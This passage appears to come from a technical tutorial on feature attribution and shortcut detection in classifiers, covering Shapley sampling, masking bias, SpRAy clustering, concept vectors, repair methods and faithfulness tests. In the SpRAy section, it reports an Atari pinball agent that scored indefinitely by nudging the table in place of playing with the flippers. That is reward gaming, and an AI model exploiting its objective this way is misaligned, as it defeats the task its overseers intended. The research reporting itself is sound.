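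Suppose the engineer pastes the tag onto a film without a lesion. The output rises from 0 to 0.9, so the classifier relies on the tag, although the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion all gave it zero. Those methods were applied to the film with the lesion, where the tag makes no difference to what they measure. The Shapley values and the equally weighted fit detect the tag's effect because they include a version of the film with the tag and no lesion. Both give the tag 0.45, which is only half of the 0.9 rise that would harm a healthy patient.

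The scores can also be unstable. If the tag measured 1.1 instead of 0.9, integrated gradients would give it 1.1 and the lesion 0, so a modest change to the film would reverse the explanation. The Shapley values would move only to 0.5 for the lesion and 0.6 for the tag.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) warn more generally in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a zero from integrated gradients or SHAP does not imply that the output is insensitive to that part of the input. They recommend running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs once the user has stated the question exactly. In this case, the engineer can answer her question with one extra run, on the film with the tag and no lesion.

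### What stands in for a removed part

In the example, zero meant absence, so removing a part was simple. A real classifier needs a complete film, so something has to fill the gap. Common choices for images are black or grey pixels, a blurred version of the region, and neighbouring pixels stretched over it. Each of these can leave some of the original information in place or add new information. Black resembles healthy lung on an X-ray, so blackening a cloudy patch may make the lung look healthy. Covert and colleagues note that blurring fails to remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. On an X-ray, it would probably erase the lettering on a tag but leave much of a large cloudy region in a lung.

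A generative model can fill the removed region with realistic content that fits the rest of the image. This avoids grey rectangles, but the result depends on the model's training data. If nearly all the films in that data had tags, the generative model might replace a tag with another tag, and the classifier's output would hardly change.

In a table, setting income to zero doesn't remove it, because an income of zero is also information. Many methods instead use the column's average, or run the model with several values sampled from the data and average the outputs. The two methods can give different results unless the model is linear. Suppose the lesion on a film measures 0.5, the tag measures 0.9 on half of all films and 0 on the rest, and the classifier returns the larger of the two measurements. With the average tag, 0.45, it returns max(0.5, 0.45) = 0.5. With sampled tags, it returns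 0.9 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.7. The average can also be a value that never occurs in the data, as 0.45 is here.

To remove a feature from tabular data, LIME replaces its value with a sampled value that differs from the original. If the feature can only be "yes" or "no", a "yes" always becomes a "no". The replacement still depends on the original value, so Covert and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully remove the feature.

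### Independent or conditional sampling

When a program samples replacement values, it can draw them independently of the parts that remain or choose values that fit those parts. Let x_S be the parts that remain and X_rest the sampled ones. The two definitions are

independent: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from the whole dataset

conditional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from cases that share x_S

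The choice matters when parts are correlated. Suppose a bank's model uses only whether an applicant has missed a payment, and refuses the loan if they have. Half of all applicants have missed a payment. The bank also records which applicants have a low credit band, and 90% of those have missed a payment. For one applicant with a missed payment and a low credit band, the model outputs 1, meaning refusal.

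Without any information, the average output is 0.5. Knowing that the applicant missed a payment raises it to 1 under either definition. If only the credit band is known, independent sampling still gives 0.5, since the model ignores the band. Conditional sampling gives 0.9, because 90% of applicants with that band have missed a payment. The Shapley values are as follows.

| Sampling | Missed payment | Credit band |
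|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Conditional sampling gives the credit band 40% of the total even though the model ignores it. An applicant who read this explanation might try to improve the band, which would not change the decision.

The main objection to independent sampling is that it combines values that do not occur together, such as a child's lungs in an adult's chest. The model saw no such cases in training, so its outputs for them may be erratic and poor evidence of how it behaves on real films. Covert and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for conditional averaging. They interpret v(S) as the model's prediction from partial information, such as the probability of disease given only the left lung, and prove that only conditional averaging makes these predictions consistent with both the laws of probability and the actual distribution of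 the data. Sampling each part independently would be consistent with the data if the parts were unrelated.

The proof is convincing if one accepts that interpretation, but the engineer need not. She can treat v(S) as the result of an experiment that changes the model's inputs, in which case the model's response to an unusual combination is a fact about the model. The disagreement is therefore largely about what the score should measure, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that neither approach suits every purpose. Independent sampling is the better choice for the hospital tag, because conditional sampling could assign part of the tag's score to another mark of the same hospital, one the classifier doesn't use.

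Conditional sampling is also hard to do. A program could search the dataset for cases that match the remaining parts, but it soon runs out of matches when there are many parts or the measurements are continuous. Covert and colleagues describe several approximations, such as assuming that the data follow a simple distribution or training a second model to predict the first one's output from incomplete inputs.

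Readers can't tell from the name SHAP which kind of sampling an explanation uses. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional averages, then allow an assumption of independence to simplify computation. According to Covert and colleagues, the SHAP software samples independently by default. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) distinguishes variants of the method by how they remove features.

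### The bias from masked inputs

The masked copies usually look unlike the training data, whatever replaces the removed parts. The resulting missingness bias, described earlier for deleted image patches, can distort all the methods in this section. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly classified as containing a tumour. Blacking out irrelevant regions changed the network's prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

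Suppose every black patch lowers the tumour score by 0.1, whatever it covers. Occlusion then gives each empty patch a score of 0.1, as if empty patches were evidence of a tumour. Averaging over more masked copies doesn't remove the error, because it always goes in the same direction.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and unmasked inputs:

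bias = Σ p_masked(c) · ln( p_masked(c) / p_clean(c) )

The sum runs over the classes c, and p(c) is the share of inputs that the model assigns to class c. If a network predicts "tumour" for 50% of clean scans and 20% of masked ones, the bias is 0.2 × ln 0.4 + 0.8 × ln 1.6 ≈ 0.19. It would be zero if the shares were equal. A drawback is that masking sometimes hides the tumour itself, and a sensible network would then predict "healthy" more often. Sridhar and colleagues report that the shift persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely, so hidden tumours probably don't explain all of it.

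Earlier remedies include retraining the model on masked inputs or changing its architecture. In March 2026, Sridhar and colleagues proposed a much cheaper correction called MCal, which leaves the model alone and adjusts its raw scores:

corrected scores = W·z + b

z is the list of raw scores for the classes, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. With two classes, the program that fits the correction has only six numbers to learn. It chooses them so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's prediction on the complete input. The fitting problem is convex, so the program can't get stuck in an inferior solution. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of masked parts, because the bias depends on how much is missing.

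The tests of MCal covered medical images, exam questions and tables. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, though retraining worked better on the brain scans. On two of the tables, using a popular decision-tree program's built-in support for missing values made the bias worse.

It is less certain whether the correction improves explanations. After the correction, the parts of brain scans that LIME and SHAP ranked highest better preserved the prediction when the rest was masked. But that test also runs the model on masked inputs, which are what MCal adjusts, so some of the improvement could come from the test rather than from better rankings.

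The experiment used one correction for all masking rates, which limits how much it can change an explanation of the raw scores. Adding the same constant to every output doesn't change the differences between masked copies, so each empty patch would keep its false 0.1. A separate correction for each rate could remove this error by adding 0.1 for every masked patch. But MCal learns to restore the original prediction, so it may also compensate for real evidence that the masking removed.

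MCal also needs the raw scores for complete and masked inputs, so the engineer could not use it if the company's service returned only a diagnosis.

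## Finding a model's general strategies from many explanations

A heatmap explains one prediction. If it highlights the hospital tag on one patient's film, the engineer still doesn't know how the classifier treats tagged films in general. A heatmap that doesn't highlight a tag can mislead her too. Delzer and Bender point out that a model that relies on a spurious cue may have sensible explanations for inputs that lack it. If a fifth of the films in a class had the tag, ten films drawn at random would include no tagged films about 11% of the time. If only 1% had it, a hundred random films would still include none 37% of the time.

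### Generalising from a few examples

*EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) measured how well an impression from one explanation holds for others. Its example is a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one positive review, SHAP gave the word "memorable" a score of 0.48 and "for" a score of −0.02. A reader might well conclude that strongly positive words get high scores and that the model ignores function words such as "for".

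ExSum turns such a conclusion into a rule that a program can check. The rule specifies which words it applies to and what range their scores should fall in. Its coverage is the share of all words it applies to. Its validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the range, and its sharpness is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen word's score would fall outside the range.

According to the first rule, words more positive than "memorable" score between 0.48 and 1. The rule covered 1.6% of words and was right for only 3.1% of them (its validity). Widening the range to between −0.01 and 1 raised validity to 90.4% but lowered sharpness from 99.8% to 28.6%, so a random word's score would fall in the wider range 71% of the time. The rule for function words, which predicted a score between −0.05 and 0.05, was right 64% of the time.

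The reader's impression had some basis. Strongly positive words score above 0.48 about fifteen times as often as words in general, only 0.2% of which score that high. But "memorable" was an extreme case, and its score was a poor guide to those of similar words.

The engineer could check, for example, that the tag scores above 0.3 on every film that has it, but she can only write such a rule if she already suspects the tag. She could average all the heatmaps of a class without suspecting anything, but averaging blends different strategies together. In the average for the ships, only the centre of the picture stood out.

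### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort the heatmaps of a class into groups, so that a person has to inspect only a few from each group. SpRAy first computes a heatmap for every image in the class, using layer-wise relevance propagation. It then reduces all the heatmaps to the same grid size by adding up the scores in each cell. They used a 20 × 20 grid and found similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.

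Next, the program links each heatmap to its k nearest neighbours, the k heatmaps with the most similar grids, where k is the logarithm of the number of heatmaps. It records the links in a matrix W, in which w_ij is 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and computes

L = D − W

where D has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The eigenvalues of L indicate the number of groups. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some list of numbers v, one per heatmap and not all zero, satisfies L·v = λ·v. For this matrix, λ is zero only if v has the same value for every pair of linked heatmaps. Each group with no links to the rest therefore adds one eigenvalue of zero.

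Suppose there are four heatmaps, with one link between the first two and another between the last two. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually have some links between them. If a weak link of 0.1 joins the second and third heatmaps, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is exactly zero, but the jump from 0.095 to 2, known as the eigengap, still indicates two groups. With a full link of 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414, and no single jump stands out. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

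A standard clustering method then uses the lists v to assign each heatmap to a group. A person looks at examples from each group, often using a two-dimensional map that places similar heatmaps close together, and decides what they have in common. Finally, the person adds or removes the suspected cue and observes the model's output. This step is necessary because a cluster shows only that the attribution method produced similar scores for those images.

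### Horses, aeroplanes and pinball

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, the collection of photographs with the source tags. One, of an older type, summarised local edge patterns in a long list of statistics, called a Fisher vector, and applied a linear model to it. The other was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet. Average precision for "horse" would be 100% if every horse picture ranked above all the others. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.5% and the neural network 81.6%, which gives almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

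The Fisher vector model's heatmaps highlighted the source tag, while the network's highlighted the horse and rider. The editing tests described earlier, on pictures of horses and a Ferrari, confirmed that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag and the network did not.

SpRAy found four strategies that the Fisher vector model used for "horse":

- detecting a horse and rider;
- detecting the source tag in upright pictures;
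- detecting the source tag in wide pictures;
- detecting hurdles and other things that appear at riding competitions.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied the same procedure to the photographs themselves and to the network's heatmaps. In both cases, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. So the tagged pictures formed separate clusters only in the heatmaps of the model that used the tag.

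The tag produced two clusters because SpRAy compares heatmaps by position, and the tag is in a different place in upright and wide pictures. For the same reason, SpRAy would probably work less well for a cue that can appear anywhere. SpRAy can also be unnecessary when a model uses one strategy for nearly the whole class. The Fisher vector model recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower half of the picture, and the average heatmap showed this. The model predicted "aeroplane" for a photograph of a shipwreck on land.

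The network's results for hurdles show why accuracy comparisons can mislead. How well it found horses also seemed to depend on whether the picture contained a hurdle, yet its heatmaps highlighted the jumping horse and its rider. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to the pose of a horse in mid-jump. Removing the hurdles from the pictures would have tested this explanation more directly.

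Lapuschkin and colleagues had already found the source tag by inspecting heatmaps by hand, so the horse pictures show only that SpRAy can recover a known cue. The aeroplane pictures are better evidence that it can find an unknown one. The network that ignored the source tag accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled the empty space in other pictures by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue sky. SpRAy found large eigengaps for "aeroplane", and one of the clusters consisted of pictures that the network recognised partly by their padding. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this spurious cue when they inspected heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand.

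The study also examined a network that played the Atari game Video Pinball better than people do. As training went on, its heatmaps came to highlight a few high-scoring parts of the table but not the flippers, the paddles meant to keep the ball in play. The network moved the ball by nudging the table, never hard enough for the game to penalise it. It passed the ball through one scoring area four times to earn an extra ball, then moved it to another area and scored there indefinitely. Nudging does score points in the Atari game, so the strategy is spurious only if the task is to play pinball as people understand it. A real table would stop the game after a few such movements.

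For the game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the researchers summarised heatmaps without clustering them. They measured the relevance of each object per pixel, relative to the average for the whole screen:

relative relevance = (relevance of object / relevance of screen) × (area of screen / area of object)

Over six training runs, this ratio rose first for the ball and then for the paddle. After about 40 to 50 rounds of training, it also rose for the sides of the wall, where the network was learning to dig tunnels that let the ball score from behind the bricks. The tunnels had no weight in gradient heatmaps. The method produces a clear general statement, but a person must choose the objects in advance.

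### Clustering with rare and complex cues

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender used SpRAy for a harder task: labeling every image according to whether it contained a particular spurious cue. Many methods for repairing a model need such labels. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation. In the most extreme versions, the cue matched the class label in 98% of images, leaving only ten images in each class where it didn't.

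They obtained usable labels for five of the nine datasets. The table gives the results for datasets in which both classes had a rare group. Each percentage is the share of images SpRAy placed in a rare group that belonged there.

| Task | Spurious cue | Correct labels in the two rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 100% and 82% |
| Early or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 76% and 63% |
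| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 20% and 58% |
| Healthy or cancerous tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | No complete set |
| Blond or not | Gender | No usable labels |

The watermark result surprised Delzer and Bender because a source tag had been the main example in the 2019 study. However, their watermark appeared in every picture and varied only in opacity. Ten pictures may also have been too few to form a recognisable cluster.

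Standard clustering programs almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender usually drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional maps. They also had to try different layers of the network and many other settings. Since they knew which cue they were looking for, they could recognise a good result. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same clusters.

Sometimes SpRAy grouped the images by something other than the colour cast. For example, it grouped tissue images from one hospital that were partly covered by a black bar, all of which showed healthy tissue in the training sample. This cluster was useless for labelling the colour cast, but an engineer looking for unknown cues would have wanted to know about the bar. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using SpRAy to label images than against using it to look for suspicious patterns.

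### Naming what the explanations have in common

After clustering, a person still has to recognise what the explanations in a group share. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, used language models for this. Their program, which needs only the classifier's outputs, divides a sound clip into segments of a tenth of a second, masks different combinations of them and records how the output changes. It keeps the most important tenth of the clip and silences the rest. Six models that can process sound then describe what remains. For each of the six, a language model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips per class into five concepts. The program reports a concept if it appears in the results for at least three of the six models.

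To test the program, Bolaños and colleagues chose five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause and laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips in which the target sound always occurred with the other sound, and another on clips without the other sound. The table shows how accurate the first kind of classifier was on new clips. Each figure is the average of its accuracy on the target class and its accuracy on all other classes combined, so guessing would give 50%.

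| Target | Companion | Accuracy with companion | Accuracy without it | Reported concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 94% | 87% | "Laughter" |
| Dog | Clock | 79% | 80% | None related to clocks |
| Bird | Wind | 89% | 71% | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car | Male speech | 90% | 77% | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 85% | 58% | "Speaking" |

Bolaños and colleagues counted a companion as learned if accuracy fell significantly without it, which happened in four of the five pairs. The program's output clearly identified three of these four. For the fourth, wind, the output was only "Continuous Sound", though someone who listened to the clips could probably have identified the wind.

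The clips with and without the companion were different recordings, so some of the drop in accuracy could be because the clips without it were harder. The classifiers trained without the companion help to check this. For liquids, that classifier did equally well on both sets, so difficulty doesn't explain the 27-point drop. For birds, it scored 85% on the windy clips and 76% on the others, which suggests that about half of the 18-point drop wasn't due to learning the wind.

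The program never reported a planted companion for a classifier that had not learned it, but it did report other odd concepts. For the classifier trained on applause without laughter, these included "Beep" and "Explosion". Bolaños and colleagues think that the sound models misclassified the dense noise of applause as an explosion, and that fragments of music sounded like beeps. An engineer who didn't know which cues to expect would have to investigate these concepts too.

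### Concept activation vectors

With a concept activation vector, the engineer first names a cue and then measures its effect on the model. Kim and colleagues introduced the method in 2018, along with a score called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The engineer collects films with and without the tag, runs them through the network and records the activations, which are the numbers that units in a chosen layer produce. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's weights form the concept activation vector v, which points from "no tag" towards "tag".

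The network's sensitivity to the tag on one film is

S = ∇f(a) · v

where a is the film's list of activations and ∇f(a) contains the slopes of the output score with respect to them. If a layer had only two units, with slopes 2 and 1, and v were (0.6, 0.8), S would be 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A small step in the direction of the tag would then raise the score by twice the length of the step. The TCAV score for a class is the share of its inputs for which S is positive. If S is positive on 180 of 200 pneumonia films, the score is 0.9.

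The method can measure reliance on a cue that has no fixed place in the image, such as overall brightness, which a heatmap cannot isolate. But the score counts only signs, so a cue with a tiny positive effect on every film gets the maximum of 1. S is a slope, so it can also be zero if the network's output no longer rises when the tag becomes clearer.

The result also depends on the examples. If most of the tagged films show pneumonia and most of the untagged ones don't, the vector will partly represent the disease. Delzer and Bender therefore recommend taking both sets from the same class. They also describe a variant that is less sensitive to noise. It divides the covariance between the activations and the cue's presence by the variance of the cue's presence. For a cue that is either present or absent, this equals the average activation with the cue minus the average without it.

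### Sparse autoencoder features

TCAV can test only a cue for which someone has collected examples. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts in the activations without being told what they are. It is a small network that converts a list of activations a into a longer list h, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs a from h. A common way to train it is to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ|h_k|

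where â is the reconstruction and λ controls how strongly the training favours zeros. Each entry h_k is called a feature, in a different sense from an input part. Researchers try to name each feature by examining the inputs on which it is active.

If one feature were active only on films with the hospital tag, the engineer could subtract its contribution from the activations and see whether the diagnosis changed. In principle, she could also remove the unwanted cue by making the subtraction permanent, so that later layers no longer received that signal.

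In a 2026 position paper that draws on earlier studies, Lee and colleagues argued that such interventions are not yet reliable enough for debugging. One concern is that the features depend on the autoencoder's training data. In one case they cite, a feature for refusing requests, found in a language model's activations on chat data, did not carry over to ordinary web text. The effect of adjusting a feature can also vary greatly from one input to the next.

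A feature's meaning may also be ambiguous. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A unit active for these sentences could represent "doctor" or "male", and no example from those data could show which. The engineer would have the same problem if every tagged film came from the same scanner. A feature that seemed to represent the tag might represent the scanner's contrast, and subtracting it could have different effects on films from another hospital. Before she could trust the repair, she would need films in which the tag and the scanner's contrast appear separately.

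### Repairing the model

Delzer and Bender also compared five repair methods, two of which don't use explanations. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, on a dataset with equal numbers of examples from every combination of label and cue. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups on which it does badly.

Two others use a concept activation vector for the cue. P-ClArC inserts a step between two layers that replaces the activations a with

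a − ((a − z) · v) v

where v has length 1 and z is the average of the activations without the cue. After this step, all films have the same amount of activation in the direction of the tag, so later layers can't use that direction to tell them apart. Any evidence of disease that lies in the same direction is lost too. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on the square of the sensitivity S.

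The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses a generative model to change each image just enough to alter the classifier's prediction. A teacher, normally a human expert, then judges whether the true label has changed. Suppose the generative model adds a tag to a healthy film and the classifier switches to "pneumonia". The teacher judges the patient still healthy, and CFKD adds the altered film to the training data with that label. Films like this one form a counter-evidence group. According to Delzer and Bender, the method can work even when the original data contain no counter-evidence, and it doesn't need labels for the cue.

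The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and cue, and then over datasets. The last column covers the five datasets for which SpRAy gave usable labels.

| Method | True cue labels, nine datasets | SpRAy labels, five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 65% | 64% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 69% | 66% |
| Group DRO | 71% | 70% |
| P-ClArC | 75% | 74% |
| RR-ClArC | 79% | 76% |
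| CFKD (uses no cue labels) | 84% | 85% |

The methods based on explanations generally did better, and CFKD had the highest accuracy on six of the nine datasets. But Sidney Bender, the second of the study's two authors, apparently helped to devise CFKD, which the study attributes to Bender and colleagues (2023). This doesn't invalidate the comparison, though it makes replication by other researchers more valuable.

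Some features of the design also favoured CFKD. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which included the kind of examples that the biased network lacked. Delzer and Bender argue that a human expert could play the same role. Deep feature reweighting works best with images that were not used to train the network, but the study had none available for retraining. In most cases the network already classified the retraining images perfectly, so the method had little to correct.

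The small validation sets made the results less certain for all the methods. On most datasets, each rare group had only two validation images, so one image could change that group's measured accuracy by 50 percentage points. Labels from SpRAy also added errors. On the follicle images, RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels.

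*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair that needs far less data. It starts from a pair of images, one with the spurious cue and one without. The program applies integrated gradients to each layer, using the image with the cue as the baseline. By completeness, each layer's scores add up to the same change in output, so the layers can be compared. The program then estimates in which layer a small edit to the weights would reduce that change the most, and edits that layer. Yang and colleagues report that one cleaned image can be enough. The engineer would still have to know about the tag to remove it from that image.

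## Checking whether an attribution describes the model correctly

Averaged heatmaps, clusters and attribution-based repairs all inherit any errors in the scores they start from. Researchers test faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the model computes, indirectly because they can't read the correct scores off the trained network. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out that researchers who already knew what mattered to a model wouldn't need to estimate it. A radiologist's approval of a heatmap doesn't show that it is faithful because, as Zhou and colleagues note, a model and a doctor can reach the same diagnosis in different ways.

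### How much methods disagree

Different methods often rank the parts of the same input differently. The median rank correlation below 0.5 that Sarpong and Commey cite comes from a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues. If two methods rank five regions of a film, their rankings have a correlation of exactly 0.5 when one swaps the first region with the third and the fourth with the fifth. One method could thus rank a hospital tag first while another ranks it third.

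*GRANITE* (2026) traces some of this disagreement to how methods fill in the missing parts of an input, for example by independent or conditional sampling, and to how they divide up joint effects. A single method can also give different answers under different settings, which *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies for models that detect floods in satellite radar images. It also warns that methods in close agreement can all be wrong. In the example with the lesion and the tag, the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion all gave the tag a score of zero, although the classifier relied on it. Attributions therefore need to be tested against the model even when methods agree.

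### Deleting and inserting parts

The most common test deletes parts of the input in order of their attribution scores, highest first, and records the model's output after each step. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a baseline and restores the parts in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. The area under each test's output curve summarises the result.

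Suppose a classifier gives a chest X-ray a 0.9 probability of pneumonia, and an engineer deletes four equal regions of the image, from most to least important according to one heatmap. The probability falls to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the area under the curve of probability against fraction deleted is 0.35. With a second heatmap's order, the probability falls to 0.85, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and the area is 0.61. The first heatmap scores better because a smaller area is better for deletion. A larger area is better for insertion.

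These are still the standard tests. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) calls them established metrics, and *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) uses both on models that monitor electrical power. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. Language-model researchers often delete only the top tokens, or everything except them. Jantsch and colleagues combined these two deletions in the scores reported earlier for questions about a paragraph. Their results can depend heavily on the dataset. A method called DePass scored 59 points on those questions and −16 on film reviews, while a random ranking scored about 2 on each.

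The main flaw in checking an attribution by editing inputs is that the edited inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%, so the damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them. Most of the first network's fall in accuracy came from the images being unlike those it was trained on, the same problem as the missingness bias in LIME and SHAP.

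The result, like the attribution scores, depends on what replaces the deleted parts (the baseline). *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a study in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the baseline.

Overlapping cues, such as two identical tags, cause another problem. Zhou and colleagues point out that the test wrongly treats whichever one it deletes first as useless.

### Retraining after deletion

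Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with the unfamiliar images that removing pixels creates. ROAR computes a heatmap for every training and test image and replaces the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour. It then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The more accuracy falls, the better the heatmaps are supposed to be. For comparison, the researchers also removed pixels chosen at random or by a simple edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

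In tests on three image collections, heatmaps from plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing pixels at random, at every fraction removed. SmoothGrad did no better than random. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did much better.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the heatmaps describe. If the engineer removes the hospital tag from every film and retrains, the new classifier can learn to use the lungs instead. Its accuracy may hardly fall, even if the original relied entirely on the tag. A ROAR score therefore depends on the information left in the data as well as on what the original model used.

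The same paper shows the difference on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label. The researchers used the worst possible ranking, which ranked the 12 uninformative features as most important, so these were removed first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held until they began removing informative features. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining gave the wrong result.

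That conclusion fits the data, but it is doubtful as a description of the model. All 16 features shared a source of noise, so a linear model would generally use the 12 uninformative ones to cancel the noise in the other four. These 12 are suppressor variables, like the brightness of the empty corner on an X-ray. The original model's predictions did depend on them, even though a retrained model could cancel the noise using only the four informative features.

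Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a different problem: blurring a heatmap often improves its ROAR score, even though blurring uses only the heatmap and so can't add information about the network. One type of blurring improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another in 74, though some of the improvements were small. ROAD, a later variant meant to remove some of ROAR's biases, had the same problem in 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons.

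The shape of the removed area probably explains this. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, without using any heatmap. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a single rectangle. A solid block can hide a whole bird, while scattered gaps leave enough pixels around them to recognise it.

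This weakens the evidence for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, so some of their advantage may come from the shape of the removed area. Song and colleagues advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone, though they don't recommend abandoning it. ROAR also requires a lot of compute. The original study trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered datasets, which would be impractical for large language models.

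### Randomising the model

A faithful heatmap should change if the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. They recomputed the heatmap after each layer and compared it with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing useful about how images relate to labels, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

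Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed substantially in both tests. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, and from the version of Grad-CAM that multiplies its heatmap by guided backpropagation, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model, so an engineer could hardly use them to find out what her classifier had learned.

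The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure of similarity. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, and the absolute values of the scores stayed correlated with the originals. But when they included the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input or by its difference from the baseline, so the input image remains visible in the attribution whatever the weights are.

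*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's outcome depends on the images and the task. In a photograph of one bird on a plain background, there is little to highlight except the bird, so similar heatmaps may be due to the photograph as much as the method. The paper instead uses images that combine two objects, only one of which determines the label. Heatmaps from trained networks highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of random networks. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test.

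The two results are compatible, because guided backpropagation may show which of two objects a network uses but reveal little about which details of that object matter. It could therefore be enough to tell whether a network uses a tag or the lung, but not which of two signs of disease within the lung it uses.

Passing the randomisation test is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that used the network's weights only to seed a random number generator would produce a new heatmap whenever the weights changed, so it would pass. Researchers still routinely use the test to rule out methods, though it can't show that a method is right. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a new kind of image network layer by layer. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* also includes a randomisation test, using 100 images for it and 1,000 for deletion and insertion.

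### Planting a cue

Researchers can also train a network so that it must use a known cue, and then check whether the attribution finds it. This is difficult because adding a cue to the data doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, therefore compared scores between pairs of models and pairs of inputs, and found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues argue that such benchmarks still assume too much. They retrained a network on a similar dataset of dogs and birds, where a correct attribution was supposed to highlight the background, and found that the network could classify accurately from either the background or the animal.

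Their own procedure first destroys the usefulness of the original image. To apply it to X-rays, the engineer could assign every film a new diagnosis by tossing a coin and then add a tag to the films labelled "pneumonia". The lungs no longer predict the label, so a classifier that ignores the tag should be right about half the time. One that reaches 95% on a reasonably large test set must be using the tag. The correct attribution then puts all its weight on the place where the tag appears:

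share = Σ |s_i| over the tag's area / Σ |s_i| over the whole film

Here s_i is the score of pixel i. On films without a tag, the same area should still receive the weight, because the classifier can use the tag's absence as evidence of health. If the engineer marked the two classes with tags in different corners, the correct area would include both corners.

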